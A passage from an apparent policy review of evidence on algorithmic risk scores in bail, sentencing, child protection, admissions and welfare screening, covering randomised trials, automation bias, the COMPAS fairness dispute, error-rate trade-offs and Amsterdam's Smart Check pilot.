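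Utah's judges had little other information, which may be why the score influenced their release decisions more. When they saw the score, they released more people without bail, with no clear rise in rearrests. Weighting the published rates by the number of cases gives a two-year rearrest rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Whether the judges' decisions were better depends on how one values each consequence.

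### Kentucky and Virginia

These trials compare cases within a short period. Studies of whole states can measure what happens after judges get used to a tool, but their comparisons are not randomised.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the effects using records of more than a million cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial did not fall.

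Virginia's sentencing tool had a similar history. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and public safety did not improve, though the tool's designers had expected it to. Judges also used the scores less as the years passed.

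Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this decline as evidence against the fear that judges gradually stop thinking for themselves. If they did, the scores should have gained influence over time. But the decline may also have occurred because judges learned that the scores added little to what they knew, or because they lost interest once the tool was no longer new.

Older studies are more encouraging but less reliable. In 2019, Jodi Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice and found lower rates of both incarceration and reoffending where courts or agencies used the tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the reductions small, although the odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, which would lower a rate of 40% to about 30%. For reoffending it was 0.85, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%. Viljoen and colleagues rated more than half of the studies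 as having a serious risk of bias and considered the evidence weak overall. Courts often adopt a tool as part of a wider reform, so differences between the years before and after may be partly due to the other changes.

### Which overrides help

An average over all judges can hide some who use a score well. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's bail study, a minority of judges improved on the algorithm when they overrode it. To find out how, the researchers went through case reports and collected facts the algorithm had not used, such as homelessness, aggravating circumstances and a pretrial officer's recommendation.

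They then trained models to predict the judges' own decisions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, adding the new facts made the successful judges' decisions easier to predict and the other judges' decisions harder to predict. This suggests that the successful judges responded to these facts consistently, while the others either ignored them or reacted erratically.

A court could use such results to give wider discretion to judges whose overrides have helped. But a few of those judges will have been lucky, and it takes many overrides to tell luck from skill. A more modest option is to tell all judges which facts the successful ones used.

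When judges override a risk score in sentencing, some may be acting on what they think the offender deserves rather than misjudging the risk. Stevenson and Doleac found that age, marital status and employment predicted sentences more lenient than Virginia's tool advised.

### Trials in child protection

The best evidence that a score can help comes from a child protection hotline in Colorado. The trial in *Better Together?* ran for 17 months from November 2020 and included 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The screen showed a score only for a randomly chosen group of households. Families that were reported again stayed in the same group. Workers could ignore the tool, but their notes show they consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

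The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the agency nor the tool's developers controlled. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit, including emergencies and substance abuse, was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for this group. Children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial averaged 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than other children.

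The agency achieved this without investigating more families overall or investigating high-scoring children more often. Investigations shifted towards children who came to harm and away from children in better health, whatever their scores. Notes from the team discussions suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. The gains were largest for complicated reports. Judging by simulations, the score alone would probably have done worse than workers using the score.

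A second trial would be useful before anyone relies on these figures. The result for the index was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. A fall of a fifth in injuries is also a large effect to get from changing which 30% or so of families get a visit. And Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, co-leads the research programme that includes the study.

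A second trial tested a later decision. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while little changed for other children. Children in the group with scores also had fewer later reports of maltreatment.

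Both trials found benefits. In Northampton the extra help went to the children with the highest scores, as most people would expect, but in Colorado high-scoring children received no extra investigations. The Northampton outcome is also less independent than hospital records, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported. Some of the fall in reports may therefore reflect the placements themselves, and it does not show whether those children are better off.

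### Why caseworkers set a score aside

Seeing a score made little difference to decisions in Douglas County, Colorado. Wildeman and his co-authors analysed recordings of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each report. A random subset of the teams could see a score from 1 to 20. The score changed only two decisions. In both cases, a high score (16 in one and 20 in the other) made workers uneasy about taking no further action. The score had no significant association with the decision to investigate.

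Workers were pleased and moved on when the score matched what the team already thought, but looked for a fault in the tool when it didn't. Some of their objections were good. The score didn't take the current allegation into account, so a badly injured child from a family with no history could get a 1. They also pointed out that a family with a high score might already be seeing a social worker. Other objections were guesses, since few workers knew how the tool calculated its scores.

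Such explanations are hard to test because a team can find one for almost any score. The workers were not hostile to the tool, and some enjoyed guessing the score before they looked. But they dismissed the scores case by case, for reasons that seemed sensible each time, so the tool had almost no effect.

When teams saw the score may partly explain why the results differ from those of the other Colorado trial. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score, so by then they had a position to defend. In *Better Together?*, teams consulted the score after hearing the call but before they had finished deliberating. The studies also differ greatly in size, and a few hundred recorded discussions could be too few to reveal changes that show up among thousands of children. A larger randomised trial in Douglas County found some change in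 investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted it and left too few cases to measure effects on children.

Officials can also be right to set a score aside. A software fault made Allegheny County's hotline tool display wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

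This is good evidence against blind deference, because nobody had warned the screeners about the fault. They could notice it because they had the same records, along with the caller's account. An error in the records themselves would have been harder to spot, and so would a flaw in the model that affected every family of a certain kind. Screeners can also resist wrong scores without deciding better than they did before they had the tool. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises another finding from the study, that a larger share of the families the county investigated received services after it introduced the tool. That suggests the county got better at choosing which families to investigate, though the agency itself decides who receives services.

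Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk models for use in investigations reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1%. This outcome, too, depends on officials, since an investigator who sees a low score may be less inclined to confirm an allegation. Most of the reduction was among children with relatively low risk profiles, so it may reflect investigators being less willing to confirm allegations as well as less abuse.

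### College admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* tested whether the choice of model influenced admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers built two models that predicted admission about equally accurately. The models were trained on slightly different past data, and more than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking depending on which model was used. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 cycle, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

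If officers had relied heavily on the scores, applicants would have done better when they happened to get the higher of their two scores. On average they did not, even when the models disagreed substantially. It is reassuring that applicants' chances did not depend on a programmer's arbitrary choice. But a university that pays for such scores can expect little improvement in decisions, because officers largely disregard them.

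Every application came with a score, so the experiment could not compare decisions made with and without one. The scores might have influenced which applications officers read first, or encouraged a second look at someone they would have passed over. The scores used past decisions to predict what the university's own officers would decide, and experienced officers may have needed little help with that.

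A trial of student advising at Georgia State University likewise found that staff used a score as one source among several. The same article reports that advisers there could plausibly have targeted roughly two-thirds of their interventions using information from outside the algorithm.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and miss errors one could have caught. It can lead a fraud officer to pass a suspicious claim because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission) or to stop a valid claim because the system did (an error of commission). Some people do the opposite and stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still does better than they do.

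Laboratory studies have found both too much deference to algorithms and little response to their advice. In one experiment on human oversight, people were less likely to step in when the machine's recommendations were least accurate. In another, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants predicting reoffending changed their minds in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in public administration through three experiments in the Netherlands. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, and others received an equivalent one from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the experiments.

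Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for what they call selective adherence, people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in an experiment with 904 participants, whether the advice came from a machine or an expert, but not in one with 1,345 civil servants. They suspect the civil servants were wary because the study came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, the second result may not hold in a country without such a scandal, or once people have forgotten this one.

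Selective adherence would be hard to detect from how often officials agree with the tool overall. An official who accepts high scores for one group and questions them for another might follow the tool 70% of the time, as might a colleague who treats everyone alike. An agency would have to compare how often officials override the tool in similar cases from different groups.

Officials in the field studies also used the advice selectively. The Wisconsin judge, the Utah judges and the Douglas County caseworkers all rejected a good deal of it. They were trained, had time to read a file, and usually knew that researchers were watching. An overworked clerk with hundreds of flags to clear may behave differently, and none of these trials tested that.

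### Person and machine together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people with a machine's help did better than people alone, but worse than either the person or the machine alone, whichever was better. Combinations did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something. They tended to beat both the person and the machine when the person was the more accurate of the two, but when the machine was more accurate, adding a person tended to make the result worse.

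When an official and a tool work together, their accuracy often falls between what each achieves alone, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no decisions the official is right in 70 and the tool in 80, and they disagree in 30. Exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so the tool is right in 20 of those cases and the official in 10. They agree in the other 70 cases and are both right in 60 of them.

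An official who settles each disagreement by tossing a coin will get 15 of the 30 right, for a total of 75, which is between her own 70 and the tool's 80. To beat the tool, she has to pick the right side in more than 20 of the 30. She can only do that if she has some idea of when the tool is likely to be wrong. A general opinion about how far to trust it is not enough. Green and Chen found a similar pattern in a laboratory study in which people predicted reoffending. Participants who received advice from an algorithm were more accurate than those who did not, but less accurate than the algorithm itself.

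*Better Together?* presents its result as consistent with the meta-analysis. The Colorado workers had heard the allegation, which the tool had not used, and they knew what information it did use, so they had a reasonable basis for deciding when to depart from its score. In many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, participants had no such advantage, and few were officials working on real cases. The average across those experiments is therefore a poor predictor of results in any particular office, but an agency that gives its staff only the data the tool uses should not expect them to improve on the tool.

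### Learning and habit in trials

Most of these trials randomised cases, defendants or families, so the same officials worked both with and without the score. If seeing a score in one case affects how an official handles the next, the cases without a score don't show how officials would decide if they had never seen one.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate four effects that such a comparison can blur. Suppose we could observe the same judge under four different histories:

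| The judge's history | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Has never seen a score | 30 |
| Sees one today for the first time | 29 |
| Has seen one in every case for a year | 24 |
| Saw one in every case for a year, but has none today | 27 |

Seeing the score immediately reduces the judge's errors by 1. Habituation, the change that comes with use, removes another 5, so adopting the tool for every case reduces errors by 6 in total. The last row shows how much the judge has learned, since even without the score she makes 3 fewer errors than if she had never seen one. But a judge who had come to rely on the tool might make 33 errors if it broke down.

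Now suppose this judge takes part in an experiment in which she sees the score in a random half of her cases. After a year she makes 26 errors per 100 cases with the score and 28 without it, because she has learned from the tool and uses what she learned in all her cases. The measured improvement is 2 errors per 100, although using the score in every case would have cut her errors by 6 compared with never having seen it. If she had instead lost some of her skill, she would make more errors than before in the cases without a score, and the experiment would exaggerate the benefit.

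Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, worry in particular about the Wisconsin design, in which a judge sees a score in only half of her cases. Because people like to be consistent, she may ignore the score to treat all defendants by the same standard. The trial would then find little effect, even if she would have used a score that came with every file. They also model judges who stop responding to a tool when it flags too many people as high risk, or after they have seen it make mistakes. In simulations based on the Wisconsin data, changing the experiment's design changed the estimated effect.

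So far this is a reason for caution, not proof that the trials are wrong. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin data found no sign that one case had affected the next, though Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. In Kentucky and Virginia, judges had the tools in ordinary practice for years and the effects shrank, which also counts against the idea that short trials miss a large benefit that grows with use.

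The remedy is to randomise officials. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design with three groups: some officials see the score throughout, some never see it, and others start or stop at different times. Comparing the groups shows how officials decide when they first see the score, after long use, and after the tool is taken away. Few researchers have tried anything like this. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them in medicine, and only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. The design also needs many officials. The Dane County trial had only one judge, but a large benefits agency could easily provide enough.

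## Do the errors fall more heavily on some groups?

A tool can improve decisions on average while its mistakes fall mainly on one group. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the mistakes made by COMPAS, the commercial risk score, fell mainly on black defendants in Broward County, Florida. The developer of COMPAS, Northpointe (now Equivant), rejected the charge. Both organisations used the same data, and the main figures on both sides were right.

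### What each side counted

According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and searched court records for new offences. They counted defendants who scored 5 or more out of 10 as flagged. This table, calculated from their counts, covers the black and white defendants they could follow for two years.

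| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended, according to the records (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those who did reoffend (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have had a medium or high score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than black ones to have had a low score.

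Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company relied on the last row, where a flag is right about equally often for both groups, a property called predictive parity. This matters to a judge, who sees the score but doesn't know who will reoffend, because a flag should mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

Some critics thought ProPublica had set the threshold too low, but when its reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as flags, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged. ProPublica's exact percentages deserve some caution. The reporters matched people by name and date of birth, and found that 3.75% of the matches in a random sample of 400 were wrong. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also questions how they put together the two-year samples.

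COMPAS did less well on Northpointe's own test when ProPublica compared men with women. Among people rated high risk, 61% of men but only 48% of women reoffended within two years. A judge who assumed that the rating meant the same for both sexes would overestimate the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it. Leaving a characteristic such as sex out of a tool can therefore harm the group that the omission was meant to protect.

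### Why the measures conflict

In the COMPAS data, equal treatment on one measure was connected to unequal treatment on the other. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived this connection from the definitions of the two measures.

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p will reoffend. A tool that misses a share FNR of these people correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) of them. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of all flags that are right. There are then (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every right one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

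FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that, in each of two groups, two thirds of a tool's flags are right and the tool misses 30% of reoffenders. The ratio of wrong to right flags is then 0.5 and the share of reoffenders flagged is 0.7, which multiply to 0.35. A group's false positive rate is this product times its odds of reoffending. In a group with a base rate of 30%, the odds are 3/7 and the false positive rate is 15%. In a group with a base rate of 50%, the odds are 1 and the false positive rate is 35%.

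An agency that dislikes this result can make the false positive rates equal, but then another measure has to differ. The table shows 1,000 people in each group. In each of the last three columns, two of the three measures match those of the group with the lower base rate.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 50%, same PPV and FNR | Base rate 50%, same PPV and FPR | Base rate 50%, same FNR and FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
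| Will reoffend | 300 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Correctly flagged | 210 | 350 | 150 | 350 |
| Wrongly flagged | 105 | 175 | 75 | 75 |
| Share of flags that are right (PPV) | 67% | 67% | 67% | 82% |
| Share of reoffenders missed (FNR) | 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 15% | 35% | 15% | 15% |

Keeping the flags equally reliable while equalising the false positive rates means missing most of the reoffenders in the second group. Chouldechova estimates that doing this with COMPAS would raise the share of black reoffenders it misses from 28% to around 70%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to let the reliability of the flags differ, as in the last column. A court could bring the false positive rates closer together by setting a higher threshold for the group with the higher base rate. But two defendants with the same score could then be treated differently because of their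 race, which is what many people mean by discrimination.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool never flags anyone wrongly. A more accurate tool also makes it smaller, so an agency that can't make every measure equal may still be able to improve all of them. If 90% of the flags in the example were right and the tool still missed the same share of reoffenders, the false positive rates would be about 3% and 8% instead of 15% and 35%.

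Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a similar result for scores without any threshold. If two groups reoffend at different rates and the scores are calibrated but imperfect, the groups' average scores must differ among people who will reoffend, among people who will not, or both.

### Who bears the difference

Which error measure matters most depends on what happens to the people flagged. Suppose every flagged defendant gets 12 extra months in prison. At the COMPAS error rates, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve an average of 5.4 extra months, compared with 2.8 for white defendants in the same position. Chouldechova ran a more realistic simulation using Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges. For all but the most serious class of charges, black defendants got longer average sentences than white defendants, both among those who later reoffended and among those who did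 not.

Longer criminal records don't fully explain the difference. Chouldechova also found it among defendants with few earlier offences and among those facing only minor charges. When she took account of age, sex, record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.7 times as high for black defendants.

If a flag led to drug treatment instead of prison, the same errors would favour black defendants. More of those who didn't need treatment would be offered it, and fewer of those who needed it would go without. A university that flags students for tutoring may therefore worry most about which students its tool misses.

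Unequal policing can distort these comparisons too, since both the base rates and the error rates are calculated from recorded offences. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

Judges without a tool face the same conflict, since the identity holds for any way of sorting people into two categories. A judge's decisions to detain may be equally reliable for both groups, yet she may still wrongly detain a larger share of the harmless people in one of them. Because of selective labels, nobody can tabulate her errors, so a court that gives up its tool still faces the conflict but can no longer measure it.

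Researchers who do measure fairness often use only one of the two measures at issue in the COMPAS debate. In the 11 pretrial studies that Desmarais and colleagues reviewed, tools generally predicted about equally well for different racial groups, though three studies found that the tools predicted less well for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that this assessment relies on predictive parity, and that comparing error rates might have given a different result.

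### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

An agency that has chosen a measure still has to meet it with real applicants. Amsterdam tried to meet its measure with Smart Check, a welfare model it began designing in 2019. It let journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw examine the results. The city had reason to be careful after the national childcare benefits scandal and the failure of Rotterdam's model. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted an applicant's neighbourhood, education, gender and children as risk factors.

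In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's screening and select which applications to investigate. The city hoped for fewer investigations and for a larger share of them to find a problem. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

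The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a form of boosting that lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the score. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, among others, who approved. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included welfare recipients and their advocates, objected. Its criticism led the developers to use fewer facts and drop age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

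### Choosing a measure

Lighthouse Reports compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures for the original version of the model.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |

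The published rates imply that, according to the labels, 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were worth investigating. As with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate had the higher false positive rate, although flags in that group were correct more often. It is unclear whether the base rates really differed, because staff assigned the labels and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective.

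Amsterdam decided to equalise the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. The city reasoned that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly on different groups. This choice is easy to defend to the public, but it can hide how often the model flags people whose applications are correct. If 90% of a group's applications had errors and the model flagged everyone in the group, it would wrongly flag only 10% of the whole group but 100% of those with correct applications. In Amsterdam's data, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged on the city's measure, and 1.7 times as likely on the false positive rate, which counts only people with correct applications.

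DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model uses the share of each group's requests that the model flags and the share of those flags that staff confirm. If the model flags 10% of a group's requests and staff confirm 40% of the flags, it wrongly flags 6% of the group's requests. If fraud is rare, that is also roughly the false positive rate, which is the share of non-fraudulent requests that the model flags. But the assessment's two figures don't show how much fraud the model misses in each group.

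### Reweighting the data

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reexamined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The city also measured the errors of its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they adopt a tool. The caseworkers' bias was the opposite of the model's, with more wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the model's errors fell more heavily on vulnerable groups than the caseworkers' errors did.

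To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the files cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled as worth investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled that way.

| | Cases | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
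| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

The two groups have the same base rate in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to raise the score for facts that are merely correlated with nationality. When in use, it can score applicants without data on their nationality.

The method worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants were now wrongly flagged at almost the same rate, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as one would expect from the identity. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap also widened, which the city had not checked for.

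Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials that a model that treats migrants fairly on average may still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. As the groups get narrower, these biases become more numerous, and harder to detect because each group has fewer people in the data.

### The pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, says that after the model flagged an application, one employee confirmed that it needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit. Staff also had training and written instructions to guard against automation bias.

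The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have removed the excess flags, but the bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals to be.

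No one has fully explained the reversal, though some of it could be chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, for example, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18% of the women, the difference would not be statistically significant. The new applicants may also have differed from those in the old files. Either way, the model's fairness in the city's tests didn't carry over to the new applicants.

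Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model with caseworkers on the same applications. Privacy law also kept the journalists from seeing individual records for their audit, so the city ran the journalists' tests and gave them totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

Members of the project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm that "contained enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

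Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, and says she and others had always said so. They would rather the city dealt with the cost of living and the distrust claimants face.

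The experiment is good evidence that removing a bias from training data does not guarantee fair results later. It is weaker evidence that no welfare model could be fair, because the city ran only one short pilot, with a badly chosen threshold. The failure came to light because the city was careful, whereas France's family benefit agency told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

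TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) describes a 65-page guide that now gives Dutch agencies more detailed advice on an algorithm's purpose, data, testing and accountability. Officials are asked to decide what bias-test result would be acceptable, but they still have to choose the measure of bias themselves. Amsterdam had already done much of what the guide covers, so the guide will be most useful to agencies that have done none of it.

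### From unequal scores to unequal decisions

A racial gap in scores need not produce the same gap in decisions, and a tool with unequal error rates can still reduce inequality if officials' own decisions are worse. In the New York bail simulation, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced racial disparities along with either crime or jailing, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. This is compatible with Chouldechova's identity, which implies that the measures cannot all be equal but does not determine how large the gaps must be. The judges had made enough mistakes that the model could improve several measures at once.

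Officials can also widen a gap between groups when they override a tool's advice. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges who departed from the sentencing tool's advice tended to give black offenders longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read this as a possible sign of bias against another racial group. In Green and Chen's laboratory study, an algorithm's advice reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but participants' responses to the advice affected the two groups unequally when defendants were at high risk.

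A 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles found little evidence that risk assessments affected racial or ethnic groups differently in practice. It also found few high-quality studies, so a real effect could have gone unnoticed.

Studies of one tool can also seem to disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose that a child protection hotline records these results for two groups of families:

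| | Group A investigated | Group B investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50% | 32% | 18 points |
| Following the score in every case | 55% | 35% | 20 points |
| Staff who can see the score | 46% | 34% | 12 points |

The gap was 20 points in the score's recommendations but 12 in the staff's decisions, so a researcher who compares the two may conclude that people are correcting a biased tool. Before the hotline adopted the tool, the gap was 18 points, so a researcher who compares decisions before and after adoption may conclude that the tool made them fairer. The first comparison is useful to an agency considering whether to let the score decide, and the second to one considering whether to abandon the tool. Neither shows how large the gap should be, because that depends on how many children in each group are in danger.

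## Does acting on a score improve outcomes?

Even an accurate and fair score can lead an agency to help the wrong people, because it doesn't identify those whose outcomes the agency can change. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe two rules for allocating support. An employment office, for example, could give its training places to the jobseekers with the worst predicted outcomes or to those it expects training to help most. The rules select the same people only if those at the highest risk also gain the most.

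Choosing trainees by expected benefit takes more data, because the office has to know how similar people fared with and without training. If it has trained only young jobseekers, it can't tell from its files how much training would help older ones.

### Four types of defendant

Imai and colleagues classify defendants by whether they would be arrested again if the judge released them without bail, and whether they would be if the judge demanded cash bail. A "safe" defendant would not be arrested again in either case, and a "hopeless" one would be in both. A "preventable" defendant would be arrested again only if released without bail. A "backlash" defendant would be arrested again only if the judge demanded cash bail, perhaps because he lost his job while in jail.

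A risk score estimates the chance of a new arrest after release, so it lumps preventable and hopeless defendants together. A triage score instead gives a defendant's probability of belonging to each of the four types. The court decides how good or bad each decision would be for each type, then chooses the decision with the highest expected value:

value of a decision = sum over the four types of (probability of the type × value of the decision for that type)

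The invented table below shows three groups of 100 defendants.

| Risk group | Safe | Backlash | Preventable | Hopeless | New arrests if all are released | New arrests if all face cash bail | Arrests prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Medium | 50 | 5 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| High | 20 | 5 | 8 | 67 | 75 | 72 | 3 |

A judge who followed the risk scores would demand bail from the high-risk group first and prevent 3 arrests, whereas demanding it from the medium-risk group would prevent 25. The scores are perfectly calibrated and rank the groups correctly, so no test of their accuracy would show that bail prevents more arrests in the medium-risk group.

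The right decision also depends on the court's values. If the court considers a demand for bail one tenth as bad as a new arrest, bail is worthwhile only for the medium-risk group, where it prevents 25 arrests and does harm equivalent to 10. But the court may also regret demanding bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. If it counts each such case as 0.4 of an arrest, the 55 cases in the medium-risk group add 22 to the harm, for a total of 32, and bail is no longer worthwhile for any group.

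Nobody can observe a defendant's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. So far, Imai and colleagues offer a way to compare decision-making systems by their average value without sorting individuals into types, but they have not built a triage score for any court. The method assumes that the judges' decisions did not depend on relevant information missing from the data. This is plausible for their Utah trial, because the researchers obtained the documents the judges had used.

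In an analysis of Utah cases, whether judges decided better with the Public Safety Assessment depended on the weights given to detention, crime and regret. The assessment had made judges more lenient, so the case for showing it to them is stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail. Giving some weight to regret also tended to favour the assessment, but the effect weakened as that weight increased, because the researchers' formula then also penalised releases that bail would have made safer. Once the researchers distinguished defendants whose crimes bail would prevent from those who would offend either way, it became less clear whether judges did better with the assessment.

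A county that wants to draw a conclusion from this trial therefore has to state its weights first. It may not need the full method to do so, because Imai and colleagues acknowledge that when there are two possible decisions and two possible outcomes, ordinary costs can reproduce any set of weights their method allows, though the interpretation may differ.

### Wisconsin's dropout score

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System ran from 2012 to 2023, long enough for researchers to look for an effect. It gave schools a score from 0 to 100 for each middle-school pupil. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar pupils in earlier years had finished high school on time. The data used to calculate the score included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test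 results.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compares the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated. The AUC was 0.80, higher than for most court tools. About 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labelled high-risk. The scores generally understated pupils' chances of graduating, but this does little harm if a school only uses them to decide which pupils to look at first.

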